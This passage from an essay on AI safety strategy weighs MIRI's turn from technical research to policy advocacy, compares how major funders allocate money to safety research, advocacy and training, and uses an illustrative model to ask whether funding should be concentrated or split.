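One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. They agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term. They wanted more technical work on safety standards, and expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. This forecast has held up fairly well. Nearly three years later, three states have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress has not.

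Other critics thought the campaign would harm research. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. However, grants for technical safety have since grown several times over. Agent foundations research has had more trouble getting funding. A commenter on the June 2024 newsletter from MIRI (2024) said that the new network had received only small amounts and that researchers were still applying for money separately.

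In the same discussion, someone asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop research that people could do during one. Another commenter suggested maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful insights. By that formula, a five-year pause achieves nothing if nobody is working on alignment, and doubling the number of researchers during a two-year pause achieves as much as extending it to four years.

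MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the leaders lacked enough hope in agent foundations in particular, and that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should use the pause to increase human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Many would find that plan far-fetched, and anyone who does has a stronger reason to keep alignment researchers employed now.

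Donors have complained that they can't tell whether the new strategy works. During the 2025 fundraiser, one asked MIRI to list its recent outputs, their costs, and its successes and failures. An employee replied that agent foundations and the book were clear successes, and that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively, so the employee suggested that donors who want a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less. That is candid, but a campaign aimed at decisions in the next few years ought to be easier to evaluate than a mathematical theory. MIRI could at least ask the legislators it briefs what they did differently afterwards.

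### How large funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes the largest figures. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, after committing $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figure was about a third of its giving to all causes, which Berger (2026) puts at just over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

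Two smaller funders support a wider mix. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes grants for policy work, research and training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs yearly grant rounds open to many kinds of organisation.

| Funder | Latest published amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | On track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
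| Longview | Over $50 million in 2025 | Work on several catastrophic risks, including AI policy and research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $10–20 million for its main 2026 track | Many kinds of project that support humanity's survival and flourishing |

None of these totals separates advocacy, research and training. They don't clearly separate short-term from long-term work either, because a technical grant might pay for a monitoring tool that a company installs next month. Private grants add further uncertainty. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants because its author doesn't know the total of the nonpublic ones.

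The funders' reasons differ. Coefficient Giving wants progress on the most important and neglected problems, and puts impact ahead of moving money when the two conflict. Longview says US policy advocacy is underfunded. In support of training, Coefficient Giving cites MATS, a programme that admits only 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. With that many applicants, MATS could probably expand without running out of candidates. As with Horizon's fellows, some of the alumni might have found such jobs anyway.

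Longview's concern about advocacy seems reasonable given how fast funding for research and training is growing. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August were more than four times what AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats in the whole election cycle. But US charities can't spend on candidates' campaigns and can do only limited lobbying, so a charitable funder couldn't simply redirect its money to political work. MIRI cites its charitable status as one limit on its policy work.

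### Ways to combine the two

People can specialise by career stage and position, as Delaney suggests, and so can organisations. One commenter welcomed MIRI's split from its theorists because MIRI could now take more controversial positions without involving them, and the theorists could raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. This seems right, provided the theorists do raise the money.

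Some researchers look for work that helps in both the short and long term. Forethought, which studies questions as long-term as space governance, wants its research to lead to action quickly. According to its *2025 Fundraiser*, its plans for 2026 included supporting research on "secret loyalties", meaning AI systems that covertly serve one person or group.

An advocate can also ask for measures that gather information. Whether AI R&D is automated in 2028 or 2038, future legislators could learn from California's incident reports which failures are common. But researchers learn little from confidential reports, so the request should include a way for them to study the data without exposing company secrets. The Institute for Progress has published 23 "low-regret" ideas for dealing with automated AI R&D. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, thinks they would give governments more options later.

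Other proposals can be kept in reserve. For example, governments could adapt MIRI's draft agreement if a disaster made them want a halt. Allan Dafoe would expect its details to fail, as he would with any blueprint written years in advance. MIRI could reduce this problem by updating the technical parts every year and rehearsing the negotiation with former diplomats. That would cost far less than a campaign for immediate adoption, and participants would learn how to negotiate the real agreement.

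### The case for concentrating

Funding both kinds of work could leave neither with enough to succeed. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and passing a certain law would be worth 1 unit (all the numbers are invented). With the full amount, a campaign has a 30% chance of passing the law. With half, it can't afford both lawyers and lobbyists in the same legislative session, and the chance falls to 5%. A research centre would produce 0.24 units with the full amount and 0.14 with half.

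| How the funder spends $10 million | Expected value if half a campaign has a 5% chance | Expected value if half a campaign has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All on the campaign | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All on research | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half on each | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Splitting the money between an urgent campaign and long-term capacity is the worst choice if the campaign needs a minimum size to work, and the best if the first few million dollars produce most of the campaign's effect. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes diminishing returns of this kind, so it favours a mixture from the start.

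Lawmaking often looks more like the first. A bill with 49% of the votes doesn't become law, and a coalition that divides its effort equally among five bills may pass none of them. In September 2026, Congress had several serious AI proposals and voted on none. A small group could easily have spent that month helping each of them a little. Divided effort may not be the reason they got no vote, since leaders were unwilling to schedule even the bills with finished text. MIRI's employee drew a similar lesson from MIRI's past projects, most of which had a chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision was in charge.

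But the minimum applies to each project and can be low. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament when it got an amendment debated there. A funder with $1 billion can pay for a full-sized campaign and a full-sized research programme, while a small organisation may have to choose. MIRI's communications team had only about seven full-time staff at the end of 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Dropping agent foundations may have been the right choice for MIRI even if other funders should have paid much more to keep that research going.
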